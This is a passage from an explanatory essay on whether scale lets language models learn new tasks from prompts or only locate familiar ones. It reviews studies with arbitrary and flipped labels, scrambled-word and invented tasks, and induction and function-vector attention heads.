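| Accuracy with ordinary labels (p) | Arbitrary labels, 2 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 57.4% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 71.5% | 74.9% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

All three models learn the pairing by the same procedure, but with eight demonstrations the weakest loses about 6 points when the labels are arbitrary, the middle one 3.5 and the strongest almost nothing. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same order in real models and took this as a sign that small models rely on the meaning of labels while large ones learn the pairing. In the illustration, the weak model loses more because it misjudges the demonstrations and so learns less about the pairing from them.

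The illustration assumes the model knows the prompt is about sentiment, which a small model may not work out from bare "foo" and "bar". It also can't produce a model that does well with ordinary labels but stays at chance with arbitrary ones after many demonstrations. Such a model would have a real weakness in learning from context, but its arbitrary-label score alone would not be enough to show it.

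Another test by Jerry Wei and colleagues shows how much the models relied on familiar material. The researchers replaced words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt. The small models generally fell to chance once a quarter to a half of the words had changed. When every word had changed, even the largest models failed on almost all the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a person would also find this nearly impossible, so it doesn't prove that the models can't learn, but the demonstrations were of little use without the meaning of the words.

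In the other test they made the prompt more informative, with wording such as "Review" and "Sentiment" in place of "Input" and "Output", while keeping the arbitrary labels. The smallest Codex model did worse on all three of the tasks they tried, and the largest was unaffected, even though a clue to the task should help a model locate it. The researchers suggest that words with strong associations may lead a small model to answer from its training and ignore the pairs in the prompt. If that is right, larger models have gained more than skill and the ability to locate the task. They have also become better able to keep using the pairs in the prompt when familiar words suggest another answer.

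### Sixteen hidden numbers

Jerry Wei and colleagues also designed a numerical task that requires more than choosing between two pairings. Each input is a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. A hidden rule multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Lists whose total exceeds a threshold get one label, and the rest get the other. The model sees 16 examples of each label and then classifies a new list. The researchers drew new coefficients at random each time and never showed them to the model, so it could not have seen the particular rule in training.

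The largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones scored no more than 9 points above it. This seems to be better evidence of task learning in larger models than any result from experiments with "foo" and "bar", but it has three weaknesses.

First, each score is based on 100 test questions, so a model that only guesses would score at least 9 points above chance about one time in twenty. The 10-point gap between the largest model and the runner-up is only about one and a half times its standard error.

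The trend also disappeared in PaLM, the one family where the researchers could isolate size. All three PaLM models could do the task with lists of up to eight numbers, the longest that fitted into their prompts, and PaLM-540B did no better than PaLM-8B. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that size alone does not necessarily give a model the ability and that some other difference between the Codex models must matter. Neither family beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier that starts with no knowledge.

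Finally, a model could do well on this task without learning the hidden coefficients. The published procedure suggests that they are positive, like the inputs. If they are, lists of larger numbers tend to fall above the threshold. If the coefficients are also spread evenly between 1 and 1,000, a model that only added up the 16 numbers and compared the sum with a suitable cut-off would be right about 83% of the time. The largest Codex model was right 69% of the time. It may have learned only which label goes with larger numbers and roughly where the cut-off lies, but it had to learn both from the prompt.

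### GPT-3 and the scrambled words

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an attempt to build tasks that a model would have to learn on the spot. In these tasks, 10,000 common English words were distorted in five ways, and the models had to recover the originals. These are the 175-billion-parameter model's scores in percent.

| Task | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
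|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Rotate letters back into place | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

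Few-shot scores rose with model size on all five tasks except reversal, which no model could do. On symbol removal, they rose from 11% at 6.7 billion parameters to 27% at 13 billion and 67% at 175 billion. These five tasks and the ten arithmetic tests accounted for most of the growth in GPT-3's average few-shot advantage, so how we interpret that growth depends largely on how we interpret them.

The team argued that the model appeared to learn these tasks at test time. It could rarely do them without demonstrations, and they are so artificial that they were probably not in the training data, though the team said they could not be certain. The tasks are also hard because the model reads text in tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, so it has to work with letters inside units that it normally treats as wholes. The anagrams also require some searching, because a scrambled word doesn't point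 to a unique answer.

A low score without demonstrations may only mean that the request was unclear, as in the translation tests. On symbol removal, one example produced nearly two-thirds of the gain from 100 examples. One example is enough to show that the symbols should be removed, so this gain looks more like the result of being told the task than of gradual learning. The other 99 examples added the remaining 22 points. That further gain fits the acquisition view better, though the later examples may simply have made the format and the task clearer.

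The reversal task is the most instructive. Its rule, "write the word backwards", is about the simplest in the set, and 100 examples make it obvious, yet GPT-3 got less than 1% right. Presumably it had trouble handling the letters, and the examples did not fix that. If that skill limited performance on reversal, it may also have limited performance on the other four tasks, and larger models may have done better on those tasks because they were better at handling letters.

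The training data may also contain such tasks. The team searched it for overlaps with the test items, and for reversed words and anagrams they mostly found trivial matches such as "kayak = kayak". The search was weakest for symbol removal, the task on which the model did best, because there it ignored everything except letters and could not distinguish a scrambled word from the ordinary one. Words with spaces or dots between the letters are not rare on the web, where people use them for emphasis or to get past filters.

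GPT-3 did use some information that it cannot have had before the prompt. The GPT-3 team defined invented words and asked for a sentence containing each. When the prompt defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, the model wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed" at each other. The past tense came from its knowledge of English, and the meaning came from the prompt. But the team tried only a handful of words, did not score the answers, and used only the largest model, so the test does not show whether larger models are better at this.

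### Invented tasks in newer studies

More recent work has used rules that are easier to separate from ordinary language. To isolate what models get from the demonstrations, de Wynter accounted for memorisation, training, shifts in the distribution of inputs, and the style and wording of prompts. According to TechTalks (2025), a technology news site, the study collected more than 1.8 million predictions on nine formal tasks, whose exact rules leave no doubt about the right answer. One task, PARITY, is to decide whether a string such as 10100 contains an even number of zeros. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all released in 2023 or 2024.

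de Wynter found that in-context learning had a limited ability to learn and generalise to unseen tasks. As the demonstrations became more numerous, accuracy stopped depending on which model it was, how the prompt was worded or how the demonstrations were distributed. The models were inferring patterns from regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the distribution of inputs, especially when the prompt asked for a chain of reasoning. They also did much better on some tasks than on others that are formally similar. A general learner should treat similar rules alike, whereas a model that leans on familiar patterns will do better on whichever rule happens to resemble one.

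This weakens the bolder versions of the acquisition view, in which a large enough model can learn any new task from examples. It is much weaker evidence about the growth of the few-shot advantage, because the four models come from different developers and were all strong by the standards of 2020, so they do not form a series from small to large. Accuracy did not depend on which model was used, but we cannot tell from this whether a model with a billion parameters would have done as well. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

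Niu et al. provide a better comparison across sizes. They used Pythia, a family of open base models in many sizes with copies saved at different stages of training. Their tasks use random sequences of tokens, which the training data is very unlikely to contain. In one task, the model has to infer which position to copy. After "40 ids node -> ids" and "Tim crane yes -> crane", the correct continuation of "total mark Yolk ->" is "mark". In another, the model has to give an arbitrary label depending on whether a certain token appears in the sequence.

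The models could follow such patterns, so they were doing more than repeating training text. But they did worse when the sequences used rarer tokens, or when Niu et al. made the pattern harder to see. A program that copied the second item would work equally well on rare and common items. The models therefore seem to follow something looser than a rule, which works best on material like their training text.

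On the more complex tasks, Niu et al. also found that the ability developed gradually and predictably during training. It seemed to appear abruptly on the easy pattern tasks, but they think this may only be because the saved copies of the model were too far apart in training to catch the change. The gap between easier and harder versions of the same task generally persisted as training went on.

Copying from a list is very common in ordinary text, though, so a defender of the elicitation view can say that the model already knew the operation and had only to apply it to new tokens. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, 2026) gives a theoretical version of this reply, in which training enables a model to generalise beyond the tasks it has seen, and demonstrations help it retrieve similar tasks, including simpler ones that it can combine into more complex ones.

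That reply explains why models succeed on invented tasks, but it requires giving up part of the elicitation view's original claim. A model that already knows how to copy and count positions still has to work out from the examples that the task is to return the second item. If larger models are better at finding the right combination of skills, then some ability to learn from the prompt grew with size, even if every skill in the combination came from training.

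## What does it show that only some large models follow flipped labels?

Flipped labels, unlike arbitrary ones such as "foo", have ordinary meanings that conflict with the demonstrations. When a prompt marks good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", a model must go against the ordinary meanings of the words to follow the demonstrations. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that some large models did this and that small ones mostly did not, and concluded that the ability emerges with scale. This looks like strong evidence for the acquisition view, because a model that only recognised the task as judging sentiment would give the ordinary answer, and greater skill at the task would make it do so more reliably.

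### How to read the scores

The team flipped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that relies on the meaning of the words therefore keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows the demonstrations perfectly gets wrong everything it would normally get right, so an accuracy of 80% becomes 20%. On a task with two labels, a score well below 50% means the model followed the flipped labels. Copying one label from the prompt could not produce such a score, because each prompt had 16 demonstrations of each class.

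A rough calculation makes models of different skill comparable. Suppose that every answer is either the one the model would give with correct labels or the opposite. If A is its accuracy with correct labels and F its accuracy with flipped ones, then

share of answers reversed = (A − F) / (2A − 1)

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later model from the InstructGPT family, scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when all of them were flipped. By this formula, it reversed about 84% of its answers. PaLM's score fell as low as 31%. The small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often did not fall below 50%.

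The formula also shows that a model scoring 50% may still have been influenced by the labels. If F is 50%, the share is one half whatever the value of A. The model may have followed the demonstrations half the time, or the conflict may have left it guessing.

The SUBJ dataset, where the model separates subjective from objective sentences, was an exception. Every model in every family, including the small ones, lost accuracy as Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped more labels. They could not explain why. Perhaps "subjective" and "objective" are less firmly tied to particular kinds of sentence than "positive" and "negative" are. Whatever the reason, small models followed flipped labels on at least one task.

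### GPT-3 stayed at chance

No GPT-3 model passed this test. With every label flipped, all four sizes tested, including the 175-billion-parameter model, did no worse than guessing on average. The average is a slightly unfair measure of the largest model, because it includes two datasets where that model was at chance even with correct labels and so had no skill to reverse. Even so, the largest model behaved nothing like text-davinci-002.

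This limits what we can learn from flipped labels about the few-shot advantage that Brown and colleagues reported in 2020. That advantage grew with size across the GPT-3 models, but even the largest of them did not override the meaning of labels. The tests in that study did not require it to, since labels and their meanings agree in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

The role of size is also hard to judge. Jerry Wei and colleagues had to assume that the undisclosed sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models rose in the order of their names. The models' training differed too. The researchers did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to measure the effect of instruction tuning, because they could not tell whether the two families started from the same base models. For the same reason, we cannot attribute the fall from 90.3% to 22.5% to the number of parameters.

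Only the PaLM family isolates the effect of size. Larger PaLM models followed flipped labels more, though the paper describes the trend as weaker than in InstructGPT. So the effect of scale is real, but the evidence for it comes from three models, and it is smaller than in the best-known results.

### The same models after more training

Tuning changed the behaviour of these models without changing their size. No Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even with every label flipped. The tuned model followed the labels' ordinary meaning more than its base model did, on every dataset tested and at every size.

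The same tuning had made the models better at learning arbitrary labels, with the largest gain at 8 billion parameters. If following flipped labels and learning arbitrary ones were the same ability, tuning should have moved them in the same direction. Jerry Wei and colleagues suggest that tuning made the models better at learning pairings from the prompt but increased their reliance on word meanings even more. Tuning does not always prevent models from following flipped labels, though, since text-davinci-002 followed them and had also been trained to follow instructions.

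*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, reversed the effect. The team further tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets, using prompts that contained demonstrations but no instructions and had arbitrary symbols in place of the natural labels. A model could work out the task only from the demonstrations. The team then tested the models on datasets that neither round of tuning had used.

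In this test the labels of the test questions were flipped too, so here a higher score means following the demonstrations. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance. Afterwards the average rose by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, although the tuning data had contained no flipped labels. The symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels at least as well as the original base models did, but on average they were still not significantly better than guessing. They clearly passed the test on only some datasets, again including SUBJ.

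The gain took little training. A thousand steps of symbol tuning took about 16 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model on 64 of Google's chips, so the 4,000 steps used for the reported model would have taken roughly an hour. An hour of training on other material is unlikely to have built an ability from nothing. It more plausibly changed how much weight the model gives to the labels in the prompt.

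Before symbol tuning, the smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B, scored 44.2% on prompts with arbitrary labels and no instructions, where guessing would give 42.4%. Afterwards it scored 52.8%. But with natural labels and instructions its score fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, which suggests that the tuning had weakened its existing knowledge. Some of its 26.5-point gain on flipped labels may therefore come from relying less on the labels' usual meanings. The two larger sizes improved slightly on ordinary prompts.

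### A missing ability or a disposition?

A model that does not follow flipped labels may be unable to, or it may be able to but tend to do something else. The acquisition view depends on the first explanation being true, at least for small models.

In the first study, text-curie-001 scored 94% on a collection of film reviews when it was given 32 demonstrations with the labels "foo" and "bar". When the labels were familiar words but flipped, the share of its answers that matched the demonstrations was up to 74 points lower, or about 20%. So this model, at least, could learn new pairings of labels and feelings from the prompt, and its failure to follow flipped labels was not due to a lack of that ability. Medium-sized models in general had the largest gaps between the two tests. Small models often did badly on both, so they may lack the ability to learn new pairings.

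A defender of the acquisition view can answer that using the demonstrations against a strong prior is a further ability. Training leads the model to label a glowing review positive, and only the prompt indicates otherwise. Larger models presumably have stronger priors to overcome, yet the models that follow the flipped labels are large ones. Better knowledge of French or of what "sentiment" means would not produce that result.

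A defender of the elicitation view can answer that the model may have already learned the rule "give the opposite label" from training text, which includes irony, games of opposites and badly labeled lists. If so, flipped demonstrations help the model locate a familiar but improbable task, and larger models may locate it sooner because they process the demonstrations better.

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how that could work. A model judges the sentiment of each demonstrated review correctly with probability p. A label that contradicts its judgement is then p/(1 − p) times as probable under the swapped rule as under the ordinary one, and a label that agrees with it counts equally strongly the other way. Since a weak model misjudges some of the reviews, a typical flipped demonstration multiplies the odds of the swapped rule by

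(p / (1 − p))^(2p − 1)

| Accuracy at judging reviews (p) | Typical factor per demonstration | Demonstrations needed, starting odds 1 to 1,000 | Starting odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.08 | 86 | 171 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 13 | 26 |
| 90% | 5.80 | 4 | 8 |

With 32 demonstrations, the two stronger models adopt the swapped rule and the weakest does not, although all three treat the evidence in the same way. The strongest model adopts the rule after fewer demonstrations than the middle one, even if the strongest model's prior against flipping is a thousand times stronger. Larger models could therefore be more likely to follow flipped labels without being any better at learning.

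However, this account does not fit text-curie-001. If its 94% score reflects how well it judged the reviews, 32 flipped demonstrations should have multiplied the odds of the swapped rule by more than 10³³, enough to overcome any sensible prior. Yet the model mostly kept to the ordinary meaning, so it must have either given the labels in the prompt far less weight than an ideal reasoner would or never treated "positive" as a word whose meaning could change. Besides skill and location, something about how models balance the prompt against what they already know must have changed between text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002. We can't tell from OpenAI's models whether size or training caused that change.

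### Partial flipping in open models

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, questioned both the claim that large models override their priors and the claim that small models do not change their predictions. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 billion or more parameters on nine classification tasks. They recorded the prediction after every demonstration, up to the model's input limit, instead of using a fixed number of demonstrations.

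Kossen and colleagues scored answers against the flipped labels, and accuracy rose significantly above guessing, so these models did learn the swap to some extent. But their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap stopped closing as demonstrations were added. The researchers measured the gap by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. On film reviews the gap was 0.52 for the 7-billion LLaMA-2 model, 0.48 for the 13-billion one and 0.17 for the 70-billion one, which suggests that the largest model came closest to adopting the swap. On sorting news by topic, the gap instead grew with model size, from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00.

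Telling the models in words that the labels had changed helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference once there were many. The lack of an instruction therefore doesn't explain why the models didn't fully commit to the flipped labels. Training seems to have a lasting influence that limits how much any prompt can change a model's behavior, at least in models of that generation.

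Two other results in the paper show that the models did use the labels. When the labels switched from ordinary to flipped partway through a prompt, the predictions began to adjust at once. The models also gave more weight to whichever demonstrations came last, though an ideal learner would weight them all equally.

The second result involves a task with no strong prior to overcome. Kossen and colleagues built a dataset from private messages between two of them and asked the models to say who had written each one. All models except one instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and in LLaMA-2 accuracy improved with size. This supports the acquisition view, since the messages could not have been in the training data and no model could have known the two writing styles in advance. However, general knowledge of how people differ in style must have helped, and larger models have more of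 it.

The choice of measure matters here too. When Kossen and colleagues put random labels in the demonstrations, accuracy often hardly moved, but the probability that the models gave to the right answer fell. On film reviews, the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) fell by 0.42, 0.41 and 0.51 for the three LLaMA-2 models, from smallest to largest, so the smallest depended on the labels nearly as much as the largest. On matching similar questions, it fell by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.29, but the smaller models struggled to beat guessing on tasks of that kind, so random labels could not make them much worse.

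### Are larger models easier to distract?

In Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, the explanation is that larger models take in more features of the prompt, useful and useless alike. Shi and colleagues worked this out in two simplified models. In the first, the task is to predict a number from a list of inputs, and the model can use only r directions, or combinations of those inputs. The best small model keeps the r directions that vary most and drops the rest, and a larger one keeps more of them. After training on long prompts, its expected error with M demonstrations is approximately

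R + [(r + 1)S + rR + rσ²] / M

Here S is the strength of the part of the task that the model's directions capture, R is the strength of the part they miss, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels. A larger r reduces R but increases the error from noise. If the small model's directions already cover everything that matters, additional directions only add error. The second model, which classifies inputs by a pair of hidden features, gives the same result. The smaller network covers the important features, and the larger one also covers the unimportant ones.

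The theory explains why wrong labels scattered through a prompt might disturb a larger model more. It explains less about a prompt in which every label is flipped, because that is a consistent rule rather than noise. In the theory's first model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstrated answers, so flipping the sign of every answer flips the sign of the prediction, whatever the value of r. In the second, the neurons come in matched pairs that respond equally to a pattern and its reverse, so flipping every label doesn't change the prediction. In both models, size has no effect on whether the prediction follows a complete flip.

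Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, using 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts per dataset, ten times as many test prompts as Jerry Wei and colleagues had used. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the proportion of flipped labels rose, while the small models' accuracy changed little and seldom fell below chance. The effect appeared in both the base and chat versions and was at least as strong in the base versions. These results support the size trend with models from a second developer. The small Llama models may have seemed insensitive to flipped labels partly because of the number of demonstrations, since Kossen and colleagues saw larger changes when they filled the whole prompt.

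To test the mechanism, the team added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. In the last layer, the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. This fits the idea of wider coverage, though attention in one layer is an imperfect guide to what determines the answer.

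### A measure that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025) claims in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models cannot flip labels at all. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight flipped demonstrations. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model on every task, which Krishna Kumar takes as decisive.

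This measure is always zero, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the label that the flipped demonstrations call for. For a good review, the true label is "positive" and the flipped label is "negative", so no answer can match both. The tasks with three or four classes have the same problem, because the study moved every class to a different label. The measure therefore can't distinguish a model that follows the flipped demonstrations perfectly from one that ignores them.

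The paper's appendix gives ordinary accuracy figures, which are much more informative. The table shows those for SST-2 film reviews with eight demonstrations. "Tuned" marks instruction-tuned models. The last column applies the formula for reversed answers and is not from the paper.

| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Share of answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
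| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |

The 8-billion-parameter base model scored well below chance, which is the sign of following flipped labels that Jerry Wei and colleagues looked for. On a second set of film reviews, both versions of Llama 3.1 and the Mistral model also scored below 50%. The models did this even though the prompt began by telling them to classify the sentiment, which contradicts the flipped examples, and gave them only eight demonstrations, compared with 32 in the earlier study. The base Llama model's score was still falling steeply, from 66.4% with four demonstrations to 37.4% with eight.

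Among the three Gemma models, which differ mainly in size, the share of reversed answers does not rise steadily from smallest to largest. The 4-billion-parameter model reversed fewer answers than the 1-billion-parameter model. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B kept to the labels' ordinary meaning more than the base version did, as happened with PaLM. On hate speech detection, the tuned version scored 53.7% with flipped labels and the base version 34.6%.

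### Newer and smaller models

Another recent study, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), also found that small models respond to labels that contradict their training. It tested state-space models, which process text through a running summary instead of comparing all its parts as transformers do, and hybrids of the two designs. It scored answers against the flipped labels. All the models, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned the swap on tasks that required understanding a given text. The learning curves of these two had the same general shape as the others'.

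*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested an extreme version of the conflict. All eight demonstrations had the same label, such as "cat", and the test item described a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had a balanced mixture of labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were. So these small models did not ignore the labels, but copying a label from the prompt is much simpler than learning to swap two labels. Eight identical labels are also good evidence that the task is to say "cat" every time.

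Demonstrations can also change which of two sources a model relies on. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that read both images and text on pictures that contradict what the models learned in training. On the colour and counting tasks, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between no demonstrations and 16, while on ordinary pictures it barely changed. Since the pictures already contained the information needed to answer, the demonstrations seem to have made the models rely more on the picture and less on what they expected to see, which is closer to changing a disposition than to teaching a skill.

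The size trend also appears in newer models, at much smaller sizes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the largest of which is the size of the smallest PaLM. The paper measured the margin, which is the log-probability a model gives to the label the demonstrations call for minus the log-probability it gives to the other label. With flipped labels, the margin rose with model size. It had two parts, one that follows the demonstrations and one that follows the meaning of the words.

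## Was the machinery for learning from context already in small models?

Tests with random, arbitrary and flipped labels measure only a model's answers, but researchers can also examine its internals to find the parts that use the prompt. The acquisition view would be weaker if small models already have those parts, since scale would then have improved an existing mechanism rather than created one, and much stronger if the parts appear only above a certain size.

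### Induction heads

The best-studied candidate is the induction head. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable.

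The table shows how this works on an invented text, "The Dursleys sighed. The D", split into eight tokens. At each position, a head in an earlier layer has recorded the preceding token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | D | urs | leys | sighed | . | The | D |
| Record of the previous token | none | The | D | urs | leys | sighed | . | The |

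The current token is the "D" at position 8. The induction head attends most to position 3, where the recorded previous token is "D", and raises the probability of the token there, "urs". One step later, the same procedure gives "leys". The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so the name need not have appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it, because no model could have memorised such a sequence from training.

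The rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

An induction head uses information written by a head in an earlier layer, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form one, and one-layer models never did. When researchers changed the design so that a single head could see both a token and its predecessor, one-layer models formed induction heads too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured benefit of context.

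Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly and early in training in every model with two or more layers, after 1 to 3 billion tokens in the smallest models and roughly 2.5 to 5 billion in the others. Even the smallest GPT-3 model trained on many times more text, so it very probably had induction heads too. If induction heads are the mechanism behind few-shot prompting, the whole GPT-3 family had that mechanism.

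### A score that stayed flat

To measure how much a model benefits from context, Olsson and colleagues compared its loss at two positions, averaged over many texts. With the sign chosen so that higher is better,

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The score was below 0.15 nats before the induction heads formed, then about 0.4 for the rest of training. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

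The score was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. The choice of positions hardly mattered, and for some choices the small models scored slightly better. Taken at face value, this means tiny models could already use context as well as large ones, which is hard to reconcile with a few-shot advantage that grows with size.

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, plotted loss by position for models of many sizes. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no context. They also improved more quickly over the early tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that larger models need less context to detect a pattern.

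The two results are compatible, because Olsson and colleagues also found that large models gain most of their lead over small ones within the first ten tokens. After that, all the models improve by about the same amount. The score starts at token 50, after most of the difference between sizes has appeared.

### Why the score and the benchmarks disagree

A short few-shot prompt can end before the 50th token. One demonstration such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" takes up roughly ten tokens, so the score leaves out the stretch of text where a few such examples would have their effect. Sharper task location would give larger models a faster start, since they could infer more from each token about what kind of text they are reading. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the faster start may also come from knowing more about the world, which leaves a model less to find out from the context. Both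 explanations fit the elicitation view.

The score also combines many uses of context. Knowing who "she" refers to, repeating a character's name and keeping to the style of a legal contract all lower the loss later in a text. Lampinen and colleagues point out that few-shot learning, where the context consists of parallel pairs of inputs and outputs, is a narrow part of this range. How loss changes with position also depends on the kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that loss falls steadily with position in text and video but not in images, where it is highest for the first pixels and near the centre.

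An average over ordinary text can hide large changes in a rare skill. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic would barely show on the loss curve. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found direct evidence of this in more than a hundred training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The average loss fell smoothly, but models learned individual tokens in short bursts at different times. A flat score therefore doesn't rule out a sharp improvement on particular few-shot tasks.

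The choice of scale matters here, as it did for GPT-3's few-shot advantage on Natural Questions. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 between the two positions and a large model's falls from 2.2 to 1.8. Both models score 0.4, but the small model's loss has fallen by 13% and the large model's by 18%. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, and they warn that a constant score does not prove that the mechanism behind it stays the same.

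### The heads that matter for few-shot prompts

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested directly whether induction heads drive few-shot accuracy. They compared these heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that they no longer matched their inputs, and replaced the head's output with the average. A head scores highly if this replacement makes the correct answer more probable.

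The researchers studied 12 base models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, mainly from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They disabled attention heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 language tasks. Many heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so the researchers disabled induction heads while sparing those in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa.

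Disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the other induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads. The difference in damage between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model it was close to zero.

Induction heads, however, affected the in-context learning score more than function-vector heads did in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with scale. In the smallest models, neither kind had more effect than random heads. So the flat score mostly measured something other than few-shot ability, and it can't show whether that ability was already complete in small models.

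Function-vector heads seem better suited to explaining few-shot prompting, and the way they work favours the elicitation view on familiar tasks. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads for a task and inserted the result into prompts with shuffled answers. In most models, this restored most of the lost accuracy. Because the inserted vector is the same for every question in a task, it can indicate which task to do but not the individual answers, which the model must get from its weights.

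However, these heads matter more in larger models, which fits poorly with the idea that scale only refined one mechanism. Their scores showed no clear trend with model size, and the highest belonged to Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model scored very low, perhaps because it was too small to form such heads. Llama 2, one of the two largest models, also scored very low, which the researchers think may be due to differences in its design. Larger models seem to rely more on function-vector heads without having stronger ones. The study stops at 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3 is 25 times larger, so we don't know whether this reliance keeps growing up to that size.

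Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads formed and kept improving slowly. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that learning simple copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. If so, scale could bring few-shot ability partly by giving models the capacity and training to develop that mechanism.

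### Separate heads for recognising and learning

Pan and colleagues inferred from models' answers that task recognition stays flat as models get larger, while task learning improves. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that carry out these two functions.

Every token has a vector in the model, and the model computes each token's score by comparing its final internal state with that vector. With the labels "positive" and "negative", the two label vectors define a plane. A recognition head moves the internal state towards that plane, which makes the labels more probable than other words. A learning head turns the state within the plane towards the correct label. If **a** is a head's output, **u** and **v** are the vectors of the correct and the wrong label, and P(**a**) is the part of **a** that lies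 in the plane, then

recognition score = length of P(**a**)

learning score = **a** · (**u** − **v**) / length of P(**a**)

The top recognition heads overlapped much more with induction heads than with the top learning heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning, no better than heads picked at random. This suggests that induction heads mainly help the model identify which labels are available. Yang and colleagues also trace poor zero-shot results to internal states that lie too far from the label plane, which is a failure to locate the task.

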